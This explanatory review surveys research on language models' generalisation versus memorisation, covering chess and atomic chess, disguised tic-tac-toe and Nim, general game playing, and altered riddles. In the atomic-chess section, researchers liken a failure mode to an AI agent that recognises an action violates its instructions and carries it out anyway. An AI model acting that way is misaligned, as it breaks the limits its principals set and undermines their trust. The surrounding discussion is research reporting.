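In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) compared several language models that had received extra chess training with his own tiny model, KinGPT. KinGPT has 25 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. It learned only from pairs of a position and its best move, so it can't hold a conversation about chess or any other subject.

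One version of KinGPT was trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions from the chess website Lichess. On puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves, it found a correct move in 82% of positions, compared with 28% for ChessGPT, a 3-billion-parameter model further trained on chess games and writing about chess. A second version of KinGPT scored 70% across 20 types of puzzle. C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, scored 54%, but on a different sample of puzzles.

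KinGPT's success shows that a model can do well on chess puzzles without any broader ability, so a high puzzle score is poor evidence of understanding. Tang infers that the larger models' scores come largely from pattern-matching, but his experiment doesn't fully establish this, because those models may have reached their scores in some other way.

Tang also found signs of brittleness in a third version of KinGPT, which learned from games that Stockfish played against weaker versions of itself. On the puzzles, only 28.3% of its moves were legal, compared with 98.5% for the version trained on puzzles. Tang attributes this to the kind of positions in the training data. But the third version had about 55,000 training positions instead of 13.3 million, and its training run was a twentieth as long, so it may not have learned enough chess.

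The results for prompts are harder to dismiss. Tang added a line to the prompt that told the model how many moves away checkmate was, which doesn't affect which moves are legal. For OpenLLaMA, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, the share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20%. For RedPajama, a model of the same size trained on the same text, it fell from 19.3% to 3.1%. ChessGPT's share changed less, from 83.7% to 81%. ChessGPT's developers had reported that such a hint raised its accuracy from 26.5% to 71.4%, whereas Tang found a rise from 27.9% to 30.5%, which could easily be chance. However, the developers' figures were for checkmates in one move, and Tang's puzzles included longer ones.

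### Whole games and the models of 2026

All of these chess-trained models are small, and GPT-5 is the only large model that Pleiss and colleagues tested above the lowest reasoning setting. Most of the evidence on stronger models using reasoning comes from ordinary games and puzzles.

Language models have improved quickly at chess. In 2025, Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science contests, launched its Game Arena with a chess exhibition between language models. The Spectator called the play woeful, but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the arena's chess rankings, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation, according to Kelly (2026) in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

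In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 models play whole games against an opponent that moves at random. According to the project's leaderboard, most 2024 models could barely compete even with that opponent. They made illegal moves, broke the test's instructions or failed to win within 200 moves. The better reasoning models of 2025 overcame these problems, so the researchers had to add a chess engine as a stronger opponent. However, the models could ask for a list of legal moves at any time, so these games are a weak test of whether they can work out for themselves which moves are legal.

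It is hard to say how strong the best models are now. Chess strength is usually given as an Elo rating, where a player rated d points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led one leaderboard for reasoning models with a rating of 1869, as Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, reports. In July, the same model led another leaderboard, called ChessBench, with 1149. If the two used the same scale, a player rated 1869 would take about 98% of the points against one rated 1149. Since this is a single model, the difference must come from how the leaderboards calculate ratings and run their games. Neither number can be read as a human rating.

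Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) compares models with people more directly. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, generated 100 new positions, each with a single best move. They came from games that began with six random moves by each side, so the openings were unusual. Models could use up to a million tokens per puzzle. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40%. Five experienced chess players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The two best solved 75%, one of them in about two minutes per puzzle, and the weakest solved 40%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set.

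The most recent figures on illegal moves come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the ChessBench leaderboard's results written by the language model Claude Sonnet 5. The blogger who published it, jonathan (2026), describes in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* how he argued Claude into its conclusions. The summary doesn't give the models' reasoning settings. The leaderboard multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move, and the best score in July 2026 was 0.915, for GPT-5.4. Neither share can be higher than 1, so at most 8.5% of GPT-5.4's games contained an illegal move. The limit was 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 24% for Claude Fable 5.

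Illegal-move rates look worse per game than per move. If a model makes 40 moves in a game and its errors are independent, a rate of one illegal move in about 450 means that 8.5% of its games will contain at least one. That per-move rate is much lower than the rates in Pleiss and colleagues' unfamiliar positions, but it would still be strange for a person who played at the same level to make illegal moves that often.

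According to the summary, 8% of a Claude Opus model's moves were legal when it worked alone, and 73% were legal when the prompt listed the legal moves. Claude Sonnet 5 and the blogger take this as evidence that language models lose track of the board. But more than a quarter of the moves were still illegal with the list, and copying a move from a list requires no knowledge of the board. At least some of those failures must have another cause, perhaps answers in the wrong format. The 8% is also hard to reconcile with Pleiss and colleagues' results, in which Claude Opus 4.6 made a legal move in about 98% of the common openings without a list.

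## Can language models play a known game under new rules or in disguise?

Unfamiliar positions make chess harder without changing its rules. An experimenter can also change one of the rules, or keep them all and describe the game as something else. After a rule change, old habits can hurt a player because a move that was good in the familiar game may now lose. In a disguised game, those habits still help if the player notices that they apply.

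In 2023, Wu and colleagues set the pattern for tests of changed rules. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on 11 tasks, each in ordinary and changed versions. In the changed versions, the models had to add in base 9, find chords on a guitar with a retuned string and write code that drew familiar objects upside down. They also had to work with programs in ThonPy, an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0.

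For chess, Wu and colleagues swapped the starting places of the knights and bishops and asked whether a four-move opening was legal. In ordinary chess, White can begin by moving a knight to f3. After the swap, that first move is illegal because the nearest knight starts on f1 and can reach only e3 or g3.

The models beat chance on most of the changed tasks but consistently did worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. None of the four was a reasoning model, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more recent test uses atomic chess.

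### Chess with explosions

In atomic chess, every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and everything on the eight surrounding squares except pawns. Lichess' rules page, *Atomic*, adds that a player who blows up the enemy king wins immediately, even while in check. Players may not blow up their own king, so a king can never capture anything.

If White opens a game of atomic chess with a knight to f3, Black loses by replying with a knight to f6, one of the most natural moves in ordinary chess. White moves the knight to g5, where it attacks the pawn on f7, next to Black's king. In ordinary chess the king would protect that pawn because it could recapture, but in atomic chess taking the pawn would blow up the king. Black can't push the pawn forward because the knight on f6 is in the way, and can't capture White's knight or move the king out of range.

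In *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* (2026), Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 200 Lichess positions with traps of this kind, half from ordinary games and half from atomic ones. In each position, the best move under ordinary rules was a severe blunder under atomic rules. The models faced the same positions under both sets of rules. On average, their moves reduced the player's estimated chance of winning 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under atomic rules as under ordinary ones.

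The models did use the new rule. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, another paper on the same study, reports that performance collapsed when the researchers left the rule out of the prompt. More reasoning effort reduced the losses, but they remained higher than in ordinary chess.

When Co and Konuganti compared the two games without selecting positions for traps, the gap no longer showed. They say in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* that the selection turns a test of average performance into a test of the worst case. Testing the worst case is reasonable, since someone who gives a model an unusual rule presumably cares about the cases where the rule makes a difference. But the gap on those positions doesn't mean that these models generally play atomic chess two to five times worse than ordinary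 chess.

Some of the gap may also have causes other than old habits. A single capture can end an atomic game, so mistakes tend to be serious, and even a player choosing moves at random might lose more under atomic rules. A strong chess player new to atomic chess would probably fall into some of the traps as well. The game was probably not new to the models, because people played 4.9 million games of it on Lichess in 2021 alone. Some errors may be ordinary chess errors, since even GPT-5 made illegal moves under standard rules when Pleiss and colleagues gave it boards with randomly placed pieces.

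### Rejecting a move and then playing it

Sometimes a model correctly worked out in its written reasoning that a move would be bad under atomic rules, then played it anyway. In the opening above, this would mean writing that a knight on f6 lets White blow up the king, then moving the knight to f6. Co and Konuganti call this "unpropagated refutation" and describe it as the main way the models failed to combine the new rule with the rest of the game.

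A model that makes this error has read the rule and applied it correctly to the move, so a simple comprehension check would not catch the problem. In *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti note that the error occurred even though the instructions stated the rule in full. They compare it to an AI agent that recognises that an action violates its instructions but carries it out anyway.

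They also see the results as evidence of "policy-level memorization", meaning roughly that a model has memorised a way of choosing moves instead of the moves for particular positions. A strong habit from ordinary chess could override the model's analysis at the last step. However, *ChessQA* (2025), a test of language models on standard chess, also lists "sound analysis but wrong final action" among four recurring kinds of error, so models can make this error even when the rules haven't changed. If habits from ordinary chess cause it, the error should be more common under atomic rules than under ordinary ones, especially where the rejected move is the best one in ordinary chess.

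### Tic-tac-toe as a game of sums

Disguised games reverse the situation, because a player who falls back on the familiar game will play well. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested nine language models on tic-tac-toe and several disguised versions of it. One is the number game, in which three numbers from 1 to 9 that sum to 15 win. The numbers correspond to the cells of the grid like this:

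| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Here is a short game in both forms:

| Player | Number game | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|
| First | Takes 2 | Marks the top left corner |
| Second | Takes 1 | Marks the middle of the right column |
| First | Takes 5 and needs 8 to win | Marks the centre and threatens the diagonal |
| Second | Takes 8 and now needs 6 | Blocks and threatens the right column |
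| First | Takes 6 and can win with either 4 or 7 | Blocks and threatens both the other diagonal and the top row |

The second player can stop only one of the two threats, so they lose. Somebody who knew only the number game could find all these moves by adding up triples, without thinking of a grid.

The mildest of the other disguises replaces X and O with B and W and leaves out the name of the game. Another adds 5 to every number, so the players choose from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30. In the last, the players try to cross a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps, and each jump length is available only once.

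Each model played 100 games of each version against a program that never makes a mistake. Where a model offered a reasoning effort setting, the researchers set it to high. They counted a move as optimal if the perfect program could have chosen it, and they ignored positions where every legal move was equally good, since nobody can go wrong there. These are the percentages of optimal moves:

| Model | Ordinary | New symbols | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story |
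|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 88.7 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 92.3 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 95.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 95.6 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 98.2 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
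| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Rada and Lisý describe performance as largely unchanged across the versions, which is clearly right for the strongest models but generous for some of the others. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose a wrong move 4.4% of the time in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 29.7% of the time in the river story. Qwen 3.5 had a similar problem with the story, while GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS had more trouble with sums to 30. Each model coped with at least one disguise, and no disguise caused trouble for all of them.

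Several models played the sum-to-15 game better than ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý suggest that the models' training data included the magic square, a famous puzzle. That makes the game a weak disguise for tic-tac-toe. Adding 5 to every number disguises it better, because the sums no longer match those of the famous square.

The disguises did make the models generate more tokens per move. GPT-5.4 generated about 800 in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 3,600 in the river story, while GLM-5.2 went from about 3,800 to 13,900.

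The amount of reasoning can matter more than the disguise. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, GPT-5 mini chose optimal moves 75.8% of the time at low reasoning effort and 92.2% at high effort. No disguise changed its play at high effort by that much. An experimenter who tested the ordinary and disguised games at different effort settings could easily confuse the two effects.

### Did the models recognise the game?

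A model that had only memorized the right reply to each tic-tac-toe board should have played badly in the river story, which has no board. Most of the models still played well, so memorized replies alone can't explain their results. But a model could still rely on memory by recognizing the game as tic-tac-toe, translating the position back to the grid and recalling the move.

Rada and Lisý therefore looked at summaries of the models' reasoning to see how often they named tic-tac-toe. Depending on the model, the rate was 58% to nearly 100% in the sum-to-15 game, 26% to 83% in the sum-to-30 game, and 19% to 98% in the river story. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro named the game consistently in every version. These rates are lower bounds on recognition, since a model may recognise a game without naming it.

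Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's results are the best evidence against memory as the explanation for good play. In the sum-to-30 game, it named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of the summaries, but 99.1% of its moves were optimal. GPT-5.4 did about as well while naming the game less than half the time. Rada and Lisý infer that models can play competently without recognizing the game, and that the remaining mistakes come more from poor reasoning during the game than from faulty memory.

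The river story fits this less well. Three models named tic-tac-toe in fewer than half of their summaries, and 70%, 72% and 84% of their moves were optimal. Of the six that named it more often, five scored above 95% and GPT-OSS scored 84%. This is what one would expect if recognising the game helped, but nine models are too few to settle the matter, and a weaker model may be worse at both recognising games and playing them. A sharper test would compare a single model's moves within one disguise when it named the game and when it didn't.

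The results for Nim, another simple game, show why it is hard to separate memory from reasoning at all. Players take turns removing any number of stones from one of several piles, and in this version whoever takes the last stone loses. Rada and Lisý started with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which in binary are 001, 011, 101 and 111. Counting the 1s in each column gives two, two and four. When all of these counts are even, the player to move is losing, because any move makes at least one count odd and the opponent can make them all even again. (The endgame, when no pile has more than one stone, needs a separate rule.)

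The models played Nim well both in its ordinary form and in disguise, such as a game of dimming light bulbs. Their play worsened most when players added stones up to a target instead of removing them, but even then GPT-OSS chose an optimal move 91.7% of the time. A model might remember the binary method from its training data, but it would still have to recognize that the method applies and calculate the counts for the current piles. This is partly memory and partly reasoning, as it probably is for most people who play Nim perfectly.

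### Connect Four without a disguise

The strongest models did much worse at Connect Four, a longer game that was left unchanged. Players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each won all ten games against a program that moved at random. But none of them won any of their ten games against a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible moves by playing many random games to the end and favours the moves that win most often.

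They also lost quickly, after 10 moves of their own on average, whereas perfect play by both sides lasts until the 41st move of the game. Rada and Lisý conclude that the models were already failing in the opening, which is plausible but not certain, because the length of a game doesn't show where the decisive mistake happened. They also say that a casual player can master Connect Four, but they didn't test whether casual players could beat this opponent. With only ten games per model, a true win rate of up to about 28% would be compatible with the result.

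Still, given these losses, a model that plays an altered version of a long game badly might play the original badly too, so the alteration may not be the cause. Tic-tac-toe is short enough for a model to check nearly every line of play, which is less feasible in Connect Four.

In Chinese chess, language models can find winning a whole game much harder than choosing a good first move. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) gave 12 models positions in which a player could force checkmate. Their first move matched a chess engine's preferred move in 26.1% of attempts, compared with 3.3% for random choice, but they won only 13.9% of the games they started with that move. They won about 4% of all the games, so a test that scored only the first move would have overstated their ability to win.

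### Rules without meaningful names

A disguise can also remove every familiar word. In general game playing competitions, programs receive a game's rules in a formal language only when play begins, according to Scientific American. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four language models rules of this kind for 35 games. The models had to work out what the rules implied, such as which moves were legal or what the board would look like after a given move, but didn't have to play well.

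The language describes a game as a collection of facts and rules. The fact "cell 2 2 x", for example, means that there is an X in the centre. In tic-tac-toe, one rule is that a column is complete if all three of its cells contain the same mark. The researchers then replaced the names with numbered placeholders such as "term1", unrelated dictionary words such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings of letters and digits. "Cell 2 2 x" could become "term4 term7 term7 term9" without changing the game's logic, as long as the rest of the description changed to match.

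With the original names, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the complete result of a single move correctly in 95.6% of cases. For a sequence of five moves, it got the final state exactly right in 73.4%. The table shows how the four models did on sequences of five moves with each kind of name:

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
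| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the decline mild. That description is defensible for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the number of exact answers from GPT-OSS fell by at least three quarters, whichever names replaced the originals. GPT-OSS had coped fairly well with disguised tic-tac-toe, so its success there is weak evidence of how it handles rules for larger games.

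The researchers also used a more forgiving measure, which divides the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one by the number that appear in either:

overlap = facts in both ÷ facts in either

If the correct state has ten facts and a model gives nine of them plus a wrong one, its overlap is 9/11, or 0.82, even though the answer isn't exactly right. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings (0.898) than with the original names (0.865). Formatting may explain part of this. In the game Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro often identified the right facts but put the brackets in the wrong places, which scored zero. With the original names, it got only 30% of that game's five-move sequences exactly right, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash got all of them.

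Every model gave the fewest exact answers with dictionary words. The researchers suggest that the words' everyday meanings interfered with the rules. This resembles Dubey and colleagues' finding that misleading pictures slowed people down more than plain blocks of colour did.

The loss of meaningful names also mattered more in longer sequences. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the gap between original names and placeholders was 8.9 percentage points after one move and 18.1 after ten. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that models without familiar words struggle more to keep track of the symbols over time. But the gap would grow even if the difference in accuracy on each move stayed constant. Suppose a model gets each move right 94% of the time with familiar names and 90% without them, and its errors are independent. It would be right 73% and 59% of the time after five moves, and 54% and 35% after ten,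 so the gap would grow from 4 points to 14 and then 19.

The models sometimes made mistakes because they relied on familiar knowledge. The written rules of a trading game called Farmers did not say that players lose the goods they hold when they switch to another kind, though common sense would suggest it. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it pointed out the omission. During the experiment, though, the models acted as if the missing rule were there. A person might well do the same, and in a conversation it could even be helpful, but the task was to follow the rules as written.

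Scientific American proposes a stricter version of these competitions, in which the rules are in plain English and breaking a single one counts as failure. None of the four models would meet that standard. In chess, one of the games with the most complicated states, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a complete and correct list of legal moves in only 15% of cases. But all of these models except GPT-OSS are older than the ones Rada and Lisý tested, and stronger models might do considerably better.

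### Writing the rules as code, and training on varied rules

One remedy is to have the language model write a program that represents the game, rather than keep track of the game on its own. Rada and Lisý describe one such method, called code world models, by Lehrach and colleagues (2025). A separate planning algorithm uses the program to try out moves and choose one. For atomic chess, the program would include a capture procedure that removes the right pieces every time.

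This should help with two of the problems above. Code applies a rule the same way on the tenth move as on the first, so correct code wouldn't build up errors as the Gemini models did. Search also handles the planning, and a search program beat the three models at Connect Four. But a mistake in the code affects every game. If a model silently added the missing rules to Farmers, the search program would plan for the wrong game. People can at least inspect the code and test it against real games, which is harder to do with what a model has learned. Success with this method would be evidence that the model can translate rules correctly and that the whole system can play, but not that the model can choose good moves by itself.

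The other remedy is to change the model. Bateni, Pratt and Whitehead (2025), in *LLM Game Rule Understanding Through Out-of-Distribution Fine-Tuning*, used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They chose solitaire card games because the rules are simple but allow many variants that play quite differently. Their software used a formal description of each variant to generate questions about how a game would progress, with written explanations of the answers.

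Fine-tuning on these questions improved the model's performance both on the variants it trained on and on new ones. The improvement on new variants matters more, because a model that had only memorised particular rules would not have improved there. Game-playing programs benefit similarly from training on many levels. But the new variants were still solitaire games, and the questions came from the same software, so some of the improvement could reflect practice with that kind of question. Training on solitaire variants might not help at all with a chess variant with exploding pieces. Rada and Lisý's remedy, a memory of past games, leaves the model unchanged and depends on practice at the game in question.

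## Why do models answer a famous riddle instead of the one they were asked?

In a popular riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The traditional explanation is that his horse is named Friday. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, it no longer needs a trick, because Monday is three days after Friday, but a language model may still bring up the horse. Changing that one word makes the famous answer pointless, whereas much of a player's old knowledge was still useful in atomic chess and the disguised versions of tic-tac-toe.

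### Thirty riddles without their tricks

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) use the cowboy riddle to introduce an experiment with 30 such pairs. They collected riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer was enough. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so there can be four people. In another original, the solver has to name something that has keys but can't open locks (a piano), and in the altered version it has keys and can open them.

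The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions ten times each, requesting one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers, and a person who independently marked 240 of them mostly agreed with it. The models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly, but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, they looked for a trick, such as wordplay or an unusual reading.

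People, unlike the models, did better on the altered riddles. The researchers gave each of 100 adults at Princeton University three original and three altered riddles, on paper and without a time limit. The adults answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles correctly.

The models differed a great deal. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 originals each model could recite almost word for word.

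| Model | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Originals recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |

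Fascendini and colleagues measured recall by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asking it to continue it word for word. All nine models could complete a well-known riddle about an echo, but there were others that none could complete. Models that recited more riddles also solved more of the originals. On its own, this is weak evidence that they remembered the answers, because a stronger model may be better at both reciting and solving.

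The comparison between riddles is more informative. When a model could reproduce a riddle more closely, it was more likely to answer that riddle correctly and less likely to answer the altered version correctly. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 for the original and by 0.76 for the altered version. For a model that started with an even chance on both, that would mean about a 59% chance on the original and 43% on the altered version. General ability can't easily explain why better recall would help with one version and hurt with the other.

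But the effect is modest, and a model that has memorized a riddle doesn't always give the famous answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, yet Gemini answered 86% of the altered ones correctly and Claude only 35%. A model can also make the mistake without knowing a riddle word for word. Qwen3.5 recited only one of the 30, though it produced close paraphrases of many others, and still got half of the altered riddles wrong.

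### How far the comparison with people goes

The scoring was partly a matter of judgement. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per riddle, then found that some riddles had other valid answers. In the tested pair of cowboy riddles, the cowboy arrives on Sunday and stays one night, then leaves on Sunday in one version and on Monday in the other. The researchers accept the answer that Sunday is the horse's name even in the Monday version, since nothing in the riddle rules it out. For the altered question "when is the end of Christmas?", their answer key lists only 25 December, although some people would give a date in January. The overall pattern was the same when they accepted only the planned answers.

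The models also had little opportunity to reconsider because, according to Fascendini and colleagues, none of them used extended reasoning. The researchers switched it off for Qwen3.5 and left the other models at their default settings. If Gemini 3.1 Pro does some reasoning by default, that might help explain why its score dropped least. The study can't show how often the same models would make these mistakes after longer reasoning.

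The comparison with people has a different problem. The researchers left out answers from people who already knew the riddle, but they couldn't do the same for the models, which had probably been trained on most of the riddles. This puts people at a disadvantage on the originals but may help them on the altered versions, because somebody who has never heard the riddle about a horse called Friday has no famous answer to resist. The results show that people who don't know a riddle usually read its altered version literally, but not what people would do after learning the original by heart.

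### ReasoningTrap

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, suspected that reasoning models were especially prone to this mistake. Their test, ReasoningTrap, has 80 altered puzzles and 84 altered mathematics problems.

The puzzles are variations on ten famous ones, with a detail changed to make the answer obvious. One asks how to measure three gallons of water with jugs that hold two, three, four and five gallons. Another is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, a medieval problem about a pair of rabbits whose descendants keep multiplying. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. One reasoning model interpreted this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growth.

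For the mathematics problems, Jang and colleagues started with questions from the AIME, an American school competition, and the MATH500 collection. They had a language model propose five unusual conditions for each question. A second model and then a person checked that the altered question was valid, had a solution and differed from the original in its method or answer. Only 84 of the 1,100 proposals passed.

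Even so, at least three of the six mathematics problems they print as samples are faulty. One asks for every x that satisfies

(x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2

and the answer key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. Another asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi), where the letters stand for the numbers 1 to 9 and the first six letters stand for consecutive numbers. The key gives 1/36. But (2·3·5 − 1·4·6)/(7·8·9) is 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller. A third asks for the least value of a + b where b can be any number above 1, so no least value exists. Six samples can't establish the error rate for all 84 problems, but a model that reasoned correctly would sometimes have lost marks for it.

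### Misreading a condition or overriding it

A model that misses the word "infertile" makes a different mistake from one that notices it and calculates the usual growth anyway. Jang and colleagues tried to separate the two by having another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judge whether it had taken in the conditions. They then calculated

accuracy after correct reading = correct answers that took in the conditions ÷ all answers that took in the conditions

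For example, if a model reads the conditions correctly in 80 of 100 answers and gets 40 of those right, its accuracy after correct reading is 50%. The other 40 would be cases of overriding or ordinary mistakes in the working. The judgement of correct reading is rough, because the judging model only checked whether part of the answer resembled any step of the correct solution. An answer could pass because it shared an opening calculation.

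Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in the faulty reasoning. In "interpretation overload", the model generates so many readings of a plain condition that it abandons the obvious one or switches between them. In "input distrust", it treats the question as containing a typing or translation error. One model did this with a puzzle explicitly described as not being the Tower of Hanoi (a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs), and then solved the Tower of Hanoi. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the conditions, usually the last or most noticeable ones.

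To find out whether training for reasoning makes things worse, the researchers compared models that reason at length with versions or close relatives that don't. These are their scores on the altered puzzles, with reported margins of about 3 to 5 points either way:

| Without → with long reasoning | All answers | After correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% → 37.2% | 74.3% → 38.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% → 38.0% | 74.2% → 38.5% |
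| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% → 52.8% | 80.0% → 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 54.0% → 50.6% | 66.2% → 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% → 65.6% | 70.1% → 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 30.2% → 38.4% | 40.9% → 39.1% |

Long reasoning clearly hurt the two Qwen3 models and Claude, made no difference to Gemini, and helped QwQ-32B when all its answers are counted. For DeepSeek, the gap is 3 points among all answers and 14 points among those where the model read the conditions correctly. The second measure excludes about 20% of the non-reasoning model's answers but only 3% of the reasoning model's, so it compares nearly all of the reasoning model's answers with a more selective set of the non-reasoning model's.

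The results in mathematics are less certain, with margins of error of 5 to 8 points either way on the AIME problems. Among answers that showed an understanding of the conditions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 57.8% without long reasoning and 57.0% with it. DeepSeek's difference of 5.6 points is also smaller than its margins of error. Only the Qwen3 models show large differences on these problems.

### Does more reasoning help?

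Other tests from 2025 don't support the idea that reasoning generally makes models more likely to give the familiar answer to a changed puzzle. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial with small edits. The accuracy of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6% on the easy versions. The reasoning models o1 and o3 both started at about 87% and fell less, to 59.8% and 74.2% respectively.

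*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference on 149 altered versions of 25 puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of them and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved 3 that o3 missed. However, the two models probably differ in more than reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning. They altered 158 short Chinese problems, mostly at primary school level, so that each needed a different method rather than just new numbers. In one original, two cars leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, and the question is still when they will meet. Claude solved 26.8% of the altered problems without long reasoning and 25.1% with it,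 so the reasoning made little difference.

The amount of reasoning has mixed effects even within ReasoningTrap. When Jang and colleagues raised o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% to 38.5%. Cutting off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens also raised its score on the altered AIME problems, from 29.6% to 51.5%, but lowered its score on the originals from 72.8% to 28.7%. Longer reasoning seems to have led Qwen3-32B away from some correct answers on the altered problems.

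All of these models are old, and the evidence on newer models with reasoning on is thin. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), a personal project, gave 94 short prompts, including modified riddles, to two GPT models (5.4 and 5.5) and two versions of Claude Opus (4.7 and 4.8). It mentions only a "handful" of prompts that still divided the models, but the models could have agreed on wrong answers to the others. A better test would give Fascendini and colleagues' 30 pairs to the same 2026 models with reasoning off and then on.

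### Three possible explanations

The most obvious explanation is that the altered riddle resembles the original so closely that the model retrieves the stored solution. One example is Malek and colleagues' puzzle about chameleons. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, which shifts all three remainders after division by 3 in the same way. The remainders start as 1, 0 and 2, so they always stay different, but they would all be 0 if every chameleon had the same colour.

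In the altered version there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the chameleons can end up the same colour, but it repeated the original puzzle's argument about remainders. Here that argument shows only that the original obstacle is gone, not how the chameleons could all become one colour. Malek and colleagues found material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and 22 of these reached a wrong answer by following the original solution almost exactly.

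They also had models rewrite 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting, so that the chameleons became football fans who switch teams. All nine models did better on these disguised versions. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and o3 from 75% to 80%. At least some of the failures therefore occurred because the easy puzzles resembled a famous one, not because the models were unable to solve them.

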